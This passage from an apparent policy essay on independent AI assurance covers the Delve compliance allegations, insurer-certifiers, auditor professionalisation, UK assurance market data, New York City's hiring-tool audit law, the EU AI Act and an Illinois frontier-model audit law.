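One of these software vendors, Delve, was a start-up valued at $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that the company had produced fake evidence, written auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them, and told clients they were fully compliant when it had skipped major requirements. The accusations cover ISO/IEC 27001 certificates as well as SOC 2 reports, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) explains, so they concern certifiers as well as accountants.

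Delve denies these claims. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company wrote that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions, and that clients may bring their own auditor. It said that similar wording across reports is normal because many companies adopt the same standard set of controls, and that its pre-written board minutes are templates for clients to correct.

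The point about wording is partly fair, but two companies can have the same control and different test results. Delve says clients receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls, but it didn't specify what the draft contains. Letting clients edit the draft is fine if it contains only the system description, which is the client's job anyway, but a serious problem if it contains test results.

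Delve's second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more contrite. Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering every active customer a free new audit, and halting all automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also wrote that the accuser was an attacker, not a real whistleblower, and had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data, and mixed invented claims with screenshots taken out of context.

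Outside confirmation of the allegations against Delve is limited. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped the company. This shows that an investor wanted distance from Delve, but not whether any evidence was fake. The AICPA says in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed SOC compliance vendor. It can discipline only its own members, and refers unlicensed firms to the state boards.

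A shop holding a SOC 2 report can look up the audit firm's licence, ask for the firm's latest peer review, and check whether the tests in the report fit the audited company. A report on Tillworth that doesn't mention refunds, for example, would be a bad sign.

### When the certifier also sells insurance

AIUC addresses the conflict differently, by selling insurance for AI agents as well as writing the AIUC-1 standard, running the technical tests and issuing the certificates. While an ordinary auditor loses some reputation if a certified agent fails, an insurer has to pay the claim, so it has a direct reason to test hard and refuse bad products. It also sees which failures cost money and can use this to revise the standard.

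The strength of that reason depends on the sums involved. Suppose an insurer earns $20,000 from certifying Tillworth and $30,000 from the premium, and would pay at most $1 million for a failure. If the chance of a full claim is 1%, claims cost it $10,000 on average. If sloppy engineering raises the chance to 4%, the average rises to $40,000, and certifying Tillworth is still profitable. With a $2 million limit and the same 4% chance, claims would average $80,000, and the insurer would lose money by certifying Tillworth. So a shop reassured by the insurance should ask what the limit is, and whether the certifier pays claims itself or passes them to another insurer for a commission.

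Even an insurer with a lot at stake might still cover a risky vendor at a higher premium. That premium would reflect the danger accurately, but the shop sees only the certificate.

The insurer also cares only about losses that turn into claims. If Tillworth's fraud model delays Spanish speakers' refunds for a week, few of them will sue, so an insurer has little financial reason to look for the pattern. After a large loss, the insurer may even want to find that Tillworth had broken the standard, because that could save it money. It would then be judging whether Tillworth had followed a standard that the insurer itself had written and tested for.

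Outside auditors check the controls for AIUC-1, which helps, but AIUC accredits those auditors. AIUC could provide a better check by publishing how many products fail, and how often certified products lead to claims compared with uncertified ones. Those figures would show whether the incentive works, and hardly anyone else in the business could produce them.

### Making AI assurance a profession

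Accountants have had over a century to build their licences and codes. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training to find out what a comparable profession for AI would need. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology published the study in July 2025. The sample is small, and many interviewees had a commercial interest in the answer.

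The interviewees mostly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They also agreed that hardly anyone has all of these in depth, so a team should do the work. They agreed much less on what "audit" means. People with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word for a precise, regulated activity, while others used it as a convenient term for marketing their services.

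Skills in this field also go out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that evaluating AI agents overlaps only about a fifth with evaluating earlier generative models. An examiner who qualified on hiring algorithms would have a lot to learn before testing Tillworth's assistant.

Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues asked wanted some form of certification for practitioners, and many proposed that their own organisation run it. Many also proposed their own organisation to write the standards. Several bodies already train and certify AI auditors, including BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. But buyers may not be able to tell a demanding certificate from one that means little, and if the most experienced practitioners see little reason to get either, buyers could come to take a certificate as a sign of inexperience.

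ISO/IEC 42001 drew particular criticism. One auditor said that a company could meet some of its requirements with very little effort or an enormous amount, and "I could build a Walmart between the two". Even a licensed, honest and skilled auditor can't assess much against a requirement that loose. Some interviewees would accept imperfect standards to get the field started, while others feared that weak ones would reduce assurance to a formality.

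Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, with additional qualifications for sectors like health care. Two interviewees also wanted regulators to be able to punish malpractice. That power may matter most, because courses can make testers more competent, but the Gujarat auditors' problem was presumably not a lack of skill.

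### Accountants or AI specialists

The AICPA argues that accountants are well placed to provide AI assurance because their profession already has the necessary rules and oversight. In a letter to the White House, it lists licences, an ethics code, reviews every three years and public standards, and proposes that a government scheme for AI assurance adopt them by reference. Accountants can rely on specialists for the AI knowledge they lack, as they rely on actuaries in financial audits. The AICPA represents accountants and so has an interest in this conclusion, but a testing start-up would need years to build a comparable system.

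SOC 2 weakens this case, because templated reports spread there even though the licence, the code and peer review all applied, at least on paper. Hiring a specialist also helps only if the CPA can tell good work from bad. Suppose a specialist reports that Tillworth's assistant resisted 400 attacks, but 390 of them were variations on one old trick. A CPA who doesn't know this will sign an opinion that provides very little assurance.

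AI specialists are more likely to notice problems in an AI system, but they may never have had to check whether a list of refunds was complete or refuse a client who wanted a finding softened. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that those who knew assurance from fields such as finance or cybersecurity were best placed to apply it to managing AI risk. Many interviewees also considered a solid grounding in data science and statistics critical.

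One interviewee feared that the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were so demanding that only the four largest accounting firms could meet them, and said this is roughly what happened. Requiring a CPA's signature on every AI assessment could have the same effect, and would shut out some of the people who know most about how these systems fail.

Who should lead an engagement depends on the claim being assessed. An accountant should lead if the claim is that a person approved every refund above $200, since that can be checked against records. Testing whether a customer can talk the assistant into paying twice should be led by a professional who specializes in breaking such systems. If an engagement covers both, the leader's profession matters less than whether the person who signs would be penalized for signing falsely and knows enough to recognize when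 to refuse.

Peer review would have to change too. If a CPA firm examines Tillworth's assistant, its peer reviewer will normally be another CPA, who may know no more about language models than the firm does. The AICPA already sends subject experts to recheck some reviewers' conclusions on SOC 2 work. It would need AI experts to do the same for AI engagements, and the testing firms are trying to hire those experts.

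## How few independent assessments there are, and why

Firms that sell AI assurance are easier to count than the reports they issue. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance goods and services. They employed about 12,600 people and contributed £1.01 billion a year to the economy.

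DSIT uses "assurance" much more loosely than accountants do, so its count of 524 firms includes some that sell advice, training, or software for testing models. A firm could be on the list without ever having given an outsider a conclusion to rely on.

The largest group is AI developers, with 225 firms, followed by 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists in AI assurance, and 33 in-house adopters. Developers and in-house adopters make up almost half of the total, and many of them presumably check AI that they built or use themselves. Some developers may also assess other companies' systems, so subtracting the whole group could undercount third-party assessors. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the ministry's plan for expanding the market, describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of it.

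The number of specialists has grown quickly, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84 in the later one, although the two studies may not have searched in the same way. Most of the 84 are small or very small businesses. DSIT forecasts that the whole market will reach £6.53 billion in 2035 if it keeps growing at its recent pace, or £18.8 billion if barriers to adopting AI fall. Neither forecast covers the number of reports issued, and the market could reach the higher figure largely by selling training courses.

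No comparable public figure seems to exist for completed third-party assessments, and business surveys haven't supplied one. DSIT's study drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Almost all of them were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), but fewer knew about bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%). These figures measure familiarity, so they don't show how many businesses had paid for an assessment.

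In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British financial firms, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for AI systems from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). "Vendor assurance" could mean an independent auditor's report or only the vendor's own claims, so this figure doesn't show how many firms had an outside assessment.

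### What the accounting firms offer

Accounting firms also sell AI assessments. In 2025, the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada, published a joint report on this work. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the two bodies wrote that many firms already offered AI services, from assessing an AI system's likely effects on people to testing whether a model met set performance criteria.

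The joint report warns that some work described as AI assurance comes from consultancies or internal audit teams that may not follow CPAs' professional standards. The two bodies expect more CPA firms to start offering AI assurance but don't predict when.

DSIT estimated that specialists and AI developers employed 96% of the people in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024. That leaves about 500 people for the 182 diversified firms, which presumably include the accountants, and the 33 in-house adopters, or a little over two people per firm. A large accounting firm can borrow staff from other departments, but two people can't produce many examinations in a year.

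### Fifty-eight audits in the research literature

Published research is another place to look for independent audits. In August 2026, Davis and colleagues published a review of AI audits that examine how a whole system fits together, not just the model. They started with 4,259 documents and kept 58.

Only 26 of the 58 documents use the word "auditor", and most of those don't indicate who the auditor works for or what qualifications the job needs. Developers of the audited system took part in 27 of the 58. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and at most two documents refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

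They also report that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach. They seem to have reached this figure by subtracting the quarter of documents that discuss the involvement of outside vendors. But a vendor who helps with an audit isn't an auditor, and an independent auditor can work without a vendor, so the finding that most audits lacked an independent outsider is safer to quote.

The review is better evidence about academic research on AI audits than about the audit market. The team searched academic databases in November 2024, so it missed anything published since, and it included only documents in English. A confidential SOC 2 report on an AI vendor would not have appeared in that search. About two-thirds of the documents propose an auditing method rather than apply an existing one, so some of the 58 audits may never have taken place.

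### No agreed criteria

The AICPA and CPA Canada consider the lack of suitable criteria for qualities such as fairness and explainability one of the main obstacles.

The joint report would let the company, or whoever hires the auditor, select the criteria. This can work well for a single report, as Tillworth's rule about refunds above $200 shows, but it works badly for comparing two reports. Suppose Tillworth's auditor examines how often the assistant grants valid requests in English and in Spanish, while a competitor's auditor examines how long customers wait in each language. Both vendors receive unmodified opinions about fairness, but a shop still can't tell which assistant treats Spanish speakers better.

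Using an existing measure also carries risks. A World Privacy Forum report cited by DSIT found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could cause harm. Vocabulary also varies by industry. People who worked on self-driving vehicles told DSIT's researchers about "trustworthy" AI, and one vehicle developer asked what "safe" actually means, while people in recruitment preferred the term "ethical".

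Auditors lack good criteria mainly for the behaviour of the AI itself. They already have good criteria for checking matters such as who can read the chat logs and who approved a refund.

A shortage of independent assessments is also normal for a young field. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government unit, compared certification schemes in several other sectors. Certification was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature, because it needs established principles, standards and assessment methods. That makes the present shortage less alarming, but it doesn't indicate how long the shortage will last.

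### Access to what the developer knows

An outside auditor depends on information that a developer may have no wish to share. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) lists what DSIT thinks auditors need:

- the limits of what the system does and what it is for
- its inputs and outputs
- the algorithm behind the model, and the model's parameters
- the arrangements for overseeing the system and managing changes
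- documents about management and governance

Tillworth could provide all of this for its own fraud model, but it couldn't provide the third item at all for the language model it rents.

Developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers, and DSIT suggests this is partly because they, unlike outsiders, can see how a model was made.

Two cases in the review by Davis and colleagues show how this limits an audit. Researchers who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics covered only one product because they couldn't get the access they needed to audit other tools. Tillworth's problem can also affect much larger companies. At the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the auditors could examine and what AstraZeneca could check for itself.

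Government testers can lose access too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release but has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The institute got its access back after 17 days. An auditor with a contract has the advantage that the client has agreed to cooperate, but the contract doesn't bind the client's suppliers.

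Davis and colleagues argue that secrecy does not justify denying auditors access to AI systems. They note that regulators get full access to the systems they audit under an international audit programme for medical devices, and that IT auditors routinely see a company's operational records, even though both fields involve trade secrets.

This argument convinces me that access is possible, but it doesn't explain why an AI vendor would agree to it. A device maker has to satisfy regulators before it can sell, and a company that shuts out its IT auditors may have trouble getting its accounts signed. AI vendors usually aren't required to have an audit, so one that refuses only goes without the report.

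Technology could make it less risky for companies to agree to an audit. DSIT points to privacy-enhancing technologies, which can let outsiders analyse data while limiting what they see. Tillworth could use such technology to let an auditor count errors in its chats without handing over customers' names, though the company would still have to want the audit.

### Scarce skills

British assurance providers say they struggle to find qualified people. They need skills in machine learning, law and ethics, data governance, and technical standards, according to *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The AICPA and CPA Canada expect some accountant-led teams to need outside data scientists or AI engineers.

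The skills shortage also creates demand for third-party assurance. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* cites a lack of skills within government as one reason defence organisations want it, since they can't do the work themselves. The same shortage makes it hard for assurance firms to find staff.

Higher pay would attract more people, but an engineer who can test an AI agent will need time to learn how to gather audit evidence, and an accountant will need longer to learn how to test an agent. Firms won't pay for that training unless they expect enough work, so the shortage of skills may partly result from weak demand.

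### Liability

There is less evidence about auditors' liability than about any of the other obstacles. DSIT's market study doesn't mention it, and the roadmap doesn't list it among its four challenges. But certifiers clearly think about it, since LRQA disclaims liability to anyone who has no contract with it.

Suppose a firm charges Tillworth $40,000 for an examination and gives a clean opinion. Tillworth's assistant then pays out large sums in fraudulent refunds, and the shops sue the firm. If the chance of a $5 million claim is 1%, claims cost the firm $50,000 on average, which is more than its fee.

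AI could make this worse because many products depend on the same few models. An accounting firm with 40 ordinary clients can expect their problems to come at different times. If all 40 use the same language model, one bad update could lead to 40 claims in a month. Insurers would have little claims history for pricing that risk.

Auditors can protect themselves by examining a narrow claim, restricting who may rely on the report, and limiting their liability in the contract where the law allows, but each of these makes the report less useful to a shop. Liability might also help explain why auditors prefer to examine the controls meant to keep a system accurate rather than its accuracy, although nobody seems to have tested this. Abolishing liability would be a poor solution, since an auditor's signature is valuable partly because signing carelessly can be expensive.

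### Cost

The AICPA and CPA Canada include costs and benefits among the factors to consider before an engagement. The cost per customer depends heavily on how many customers share one report.

If Tillworth has 400 shops as customers, a $40,000 examination costs $100 per shop, much less than 400 separate inspections would. With only 20 shops, it costs $2,000 each, which might be more than some of them pay for the assistant in a year. Start-ups are therefore the least able to pay for an examination, and they also have the least reputation to offer instead. The first examination costs more than later ones because somebody has to write the criteria and the auditor has to learn how the system works.

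Cheaper engagements, such as reviews and agreed-upon procedures, give buyers less assurance. Shared tools might help more. The AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for testing models, which independent evaluators already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that developing it into an industry standard would significantly lower costs for new assurance firms. The firms would not need to write their own test software, but they would still have to write realistic test cases and check the grading, which account for much of the expense.

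### Systems that change faster than reports

The AICPA and CPA Canada warn that evidence from one point in time may lose relevance as an AI system changes. They suggest choosing a period that covers the system's essential activities, perhaps six months or a year.

A longer audit period gives the auditor more to examine but also makes the evidence older. Suppose Tillworth's supplier replaces the language model every three months, and an auditor examines the whole of 2026 and reports in March 2027. The evidence comes from about four versions of the model, and Tillworth will soon be using a sixth.

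A chatbot assessed last year may no longer exist. Financial statements are also out of date when they appear, but the revenue they report remains a fact about the company, and investors still want them. Testing every quarter, as AIUC does, keeps the evidence more current but costs more.

ICAEW reports that one of DSIT's concerns about certifying particular audit methods was that the requirements might be too static for a field changing as fast as AI.

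### Buyers who settle for less

A shop that wants to check Tillworth's security will probably send a questionnaire that includes a question about SOC 2 reports. Tillworth attaches its report, and the shop's purchasing manager moves on to the next question. If the manager asked for an examination of refund accuracy instead, Tillworth would need months to produce one and might raise its prices, while a competitor would offer to start within days.

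Banks don't seem to insist on independent assessments either, though they have much more reason to. Wraight reports that in the Bank of England and FCA survey, 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. Outside systems made up 53% of those that mattered most to the firms, up from 35% in 2024. The firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers, and most rely on vendor assurance and contracts.

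They rely on vendors' assurances despite having concerns. Of them, 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing model risk to vendors' models. They may accept these assurances because nobody offers them anything better at a price they would pay.

Other buyers may care less about independent assessment. DSIT found that most users of AI assurance wanted it to protect their reputation and might not appreciate what else it could do. Members of the public in focus groups valued independence and distrusted assurance from a company that profits from the product, but they didn't want to read the details. They looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a quality mark, and a vendor can have a familiar brand and recommendations without an audit.

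Demand may be rising. techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes investors who require assurance evidence before they invest, insurers who consider it when deciding on coverage, and buyers who write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures for any of these, and techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance. DSIT estimated in 2024 that buyers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than they did, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody knows how much demand there is.

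### How the obstacles reinforce one another

Criteria are expensive to write and easy to copy. If Tillworth spends $100,000 developing a good way to measure whether refunds are fair, its competitors can use the method for free. Tillworth will pay only if shops ask for the result. Shops won't ask for it while every vendor measures something different, because they couldn't compare the reports. They ask instead for a SOC 2 report, which at least follows a format they know, so vendors buy that.

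The other obstacles follow from this. A model provider has no reason to open its records to auditors if customers buy anyway. Engineers don't train as auditors when there are so few auditing jobs. Because there are few engagements, each one is expensive, and insurers don't learn what claims to expect.

This account is partly speculative, since no study has traced the whole circle, and there are exceptions. The AICPA wrote the SOC 2 criteria itself and is now adding AI to them, and AIUC paid to develop a standard for agents. Both have a reason to invest ahead of demand, because the AICPA's members will sell the examinations and AIUC sells insurance.

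A big enough buyer could also create demand for independent assessments by asking every supplier for the same report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British government to do this for uses such as critical infrastructure, with the AI Security Institute helping to set the requirements. In 2024, DSIT planned to include an AI governance tool, AI Management Essentials, in government purchasing, but the tool is a self-assessment, so suppliers could complete it without an outsider examining their AI. Legislation could create demand more directly by making outside audits compulsory.

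### The British roadmap

DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024 but did not publish it until September 2025. It identifies four challenges: the uncertain quality of assurance, the shortage of skills, poor access to information, and the difficulty of keeping up with AI. All four mainly concern the supply of assurance. The 2024 study gave at least as much weight to weak demand, and its main remedy for that was a website with guidance and tools.

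The ministry considered three ways to improve quality, which ICAEW summarises.

| Option | What it would check | Main advantage | Main drawback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's training, or their skills and experience | Clients can see who is qualified | Qualifications may quickly go out of date | Chosen, beginning with a code of ethics and a skills framework |
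| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | Makes methods more consistent fairly soon | Costly for small firms, and few methods are settled | Not for now |
| Accreditation of firms | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | A recognised mark of quality | Depends on standards that are few and limited in scope | Not for now |

According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the ministry thought the market was too young for general accreditation requirements that would suit all firms. An argument against process certification was that in cyber-security, the time and cost of getting approval had put many firms off. The ministry was cautious even about the option it chose, and suggested that a regulated professional body might be premature.

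Progress has been slow. The government announced the consortium that is to build the profession in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, from the professional institute for computing that leads the consortium, sets out what it should produce in its first year:

- a skills framework
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a way to register
- requirements for access to information
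- recommendations on data standards and on developing the profession

In September 2026, techUK wrote that the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. It was also still describing an £11 million fund for new assurance tools as about to open, although the fund had been due to take its first applications that spring. The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which is supposed to make assurance claims easier to compare. The centre may be the most useful part of the programme, because it comes closest to supplying criteria.

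UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, is developing accreditation for companies that certify others to ISO/IEC 42001, which it presents as support for the roadmap. Accreditation should make the certificates more reliable, but they will still cover only how an organisation manages AI.

A code of ethics and a register would help a shop avoid dishonest or unqualified auditors, but would not tell an honest, qualified auditor what error rate is acceptable for a refund assistant. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that UKAS accredit firms that meet the institute's requirements, and that the government offer contracts for those firms to compete for. Their plan gives firms a reason to seek accreditation, whereas the roadmap largely leaves that incentive to the market. However, it depends on the institute taking on work outside its current remit when its technical staff are already in demand.

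### Whether existing standards are enough

Some accountants doubt that AI assurance needs a new system. Esther Mallowah, who leads ICAEW's work on technology policy, said in response to the roadmap that accountants can already apply ISAE 3000 to AI. Mallowah left open whether that standard is sufficient and what further guidance or standards might be needed. On this view, the profession already has rules for independence, evidence and opinions, and needs to add only what is specific to AI.

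The scoping review gives this view some unintended support. Davis and colleagues found more than 28 approaches to auditing AI systems for 33 different qualities, but mostly without an independent auditor or an established standard. Accounting standards already require independence and a consistent process. Accountants need better ways to test AI, and researchers have many. Much of the work might consist of combining accounting standards with researchers' testing methods.

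Supplying the content still requires someone to choose among the 33 qualities, define each one so that two auditors would reach the same result, and decide what counts as good enough. ISAE 3000 also doesn't give auditors access to a supplier's records. An auditor who can't get the evidence can decline to give a conclusion, but the shop still has no assessment.

I think the accountants are right that nobody needs to reinvent the rules for engagements. If so, the British consortium is giving much of its first year to problems that accountants have already worked on, such as ethics and registration. None of its founding members is an accountancy body, although it also has observers and an industry advisory group. The AICPA and CPA Canada want accountants to help write the criteria for AI and to work with data scientists, and the consortium would be a sensible place to start.

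## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits of AI

Laws can create demand for AI audits by making them compulsory. New York City was early to try this, for one kind of AI, but most employers there seem not to have published an audit.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to choose among job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool.

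The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool puts forward 100 of the men (20%) and 60 of the women (15%). The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

These are good criteria by an accountant's standards, because two auditors with the same data would get the same numbers. But the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The required figures also don't measure whether the tool picks good warehouse workers, or how it treats older or disabled applicants.

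Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these audits as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may use one that falls outside the city's definition. That definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at the score and also read the application can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

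Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received two in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool nobody has told them about. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the test calls the staff made about hiring tools.

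Each fine is small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. But each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool all year could in theory owe more than $500,000. A penalty that large would matter to most employers if the city ever imposed it.

New York's law had both a narrow definition and weak enforcement, so the city's experience can't show which undermined it more. It still suggests that an audit law may create very little work for auditors if companies decide whether the law applies to them and nobody checks their decisions.

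### When the EU AI Act requires an outside body

The EU AI Act covers far more kinds of AI than New York's law, but for most of them it lets providers assess their own systems.

Before selling a "high-risk" system in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The system's intended use determines who carries out the assessment.

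| Type of AI | Who assesses it | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as face recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself | December 2, 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI that is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often an outside body | August 2, 2028 |

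The duties for listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for products a year later. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone both.

A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management system, technical documents and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. ISO and IEC call this a first-party assessment, but a buyer who sees the mark could easily assume that an independent expert had looked at the system.

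The outside assessor is called a notified body, a certifier that a national government has designated for this work. For a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents. It can ask for the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. This assessment is much more thorough than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The system needs a new assessment if the provider later changes it substantially.

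Until suitable harmonised standards exist, a provider of a listed biometric system generally has to have it assessed by a notified body. For some systems used by the police or immigration authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body. Once the standards exist, the provider can follow them and assess the system itself, so better criteria could lead to fewer independent assessments.

Probably none of this would apply to Tillworth. A refund assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the entry on credit scoring excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Tillworth would mainly have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

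The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models does call for independent outside evaluators, but it exempts developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, according to Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies. Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

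### The Illinois Act

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York already had laws requiring these companies to publish safety documents, but not to undergo audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The bill had support from both parties and passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

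The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

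A developer can't dispute these numbers as easily as a New York employer can dispute how much weight a score carries. But a company that learns to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold would fall outside the Act. Few companies are likely to meet both tests, so the law may produce only a handful of audits a year.

#### What the auditor examines

The Act covers catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If Tillworth's supplier is a large frontier developer, its audit report will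 be public, but a shop will learn nothing from it about refunds or chat logs.

Section 10 of the Act requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models.

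Section 10 also requires the developer to summarise its risk assessments and their results in a report with each new model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework.

The annual audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than the audit of compliance with the whole Act that both law firms describe. The duty to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours and the protection for whistleblowers are in other sections (15 and 20). An auditor would probably look at how the developer identifies incidents, because the developer's framework has to cover that. But an auditor who found that the developer had reported an incident six weeks late might have no duty to mention the delay.

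The Act also does not require the auditor to test a model. The developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer could arguably comply by describing a very small role for them.

#### Who may do the audit

The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". To American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't fit this work. The attestation standards fit much better. The Act doesn't define the phrase or require the auditor to be a CPA, so a testing firm could plausibly choose another set of rules and call them generally accepted. Two developers could then publish audits done under quite different standards.

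The Act is more specific about competence, requiring an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm can therefore qualify by hiring specialists, but it must hire some before its first audit.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm, an arrangement that went badly in Gujarat. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but it is unclear whether it covers an accounting firm that resells the developer's models, or a testing firm that earned most of last year's income from evaluating them. The auditor must describe its procedures for managing conflicts of interest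 and disclose any that members of its team have.

#### Access, publication and penalties

Unlike most AI auditors, the auditor has a legal right to access all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act.

To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These precautions are understandable for material such as a description of how a model could help someone build a weapon. If the developer applied them to everything, a CPA would have trouble keeping the required record of the evidence behind an opinion, and a peer reviewer couldn't recheck the audit if its only record were in the client's building.

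The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 and describe and explain any material deviations. If there are deviations, it must also recommend improvements. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and name the people who did the work.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact only what it must to protect such things as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The two state offices can ask to see the report, but the Act appears to entitle them only to the redacted version, so the developer would decide, at least at first, how much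 of the report they see.

A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The audit might change behaviour more than the fines do, because the attorney general, journalists and customers can use a published finding. Cooley warns clients that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so they can fix problems early.

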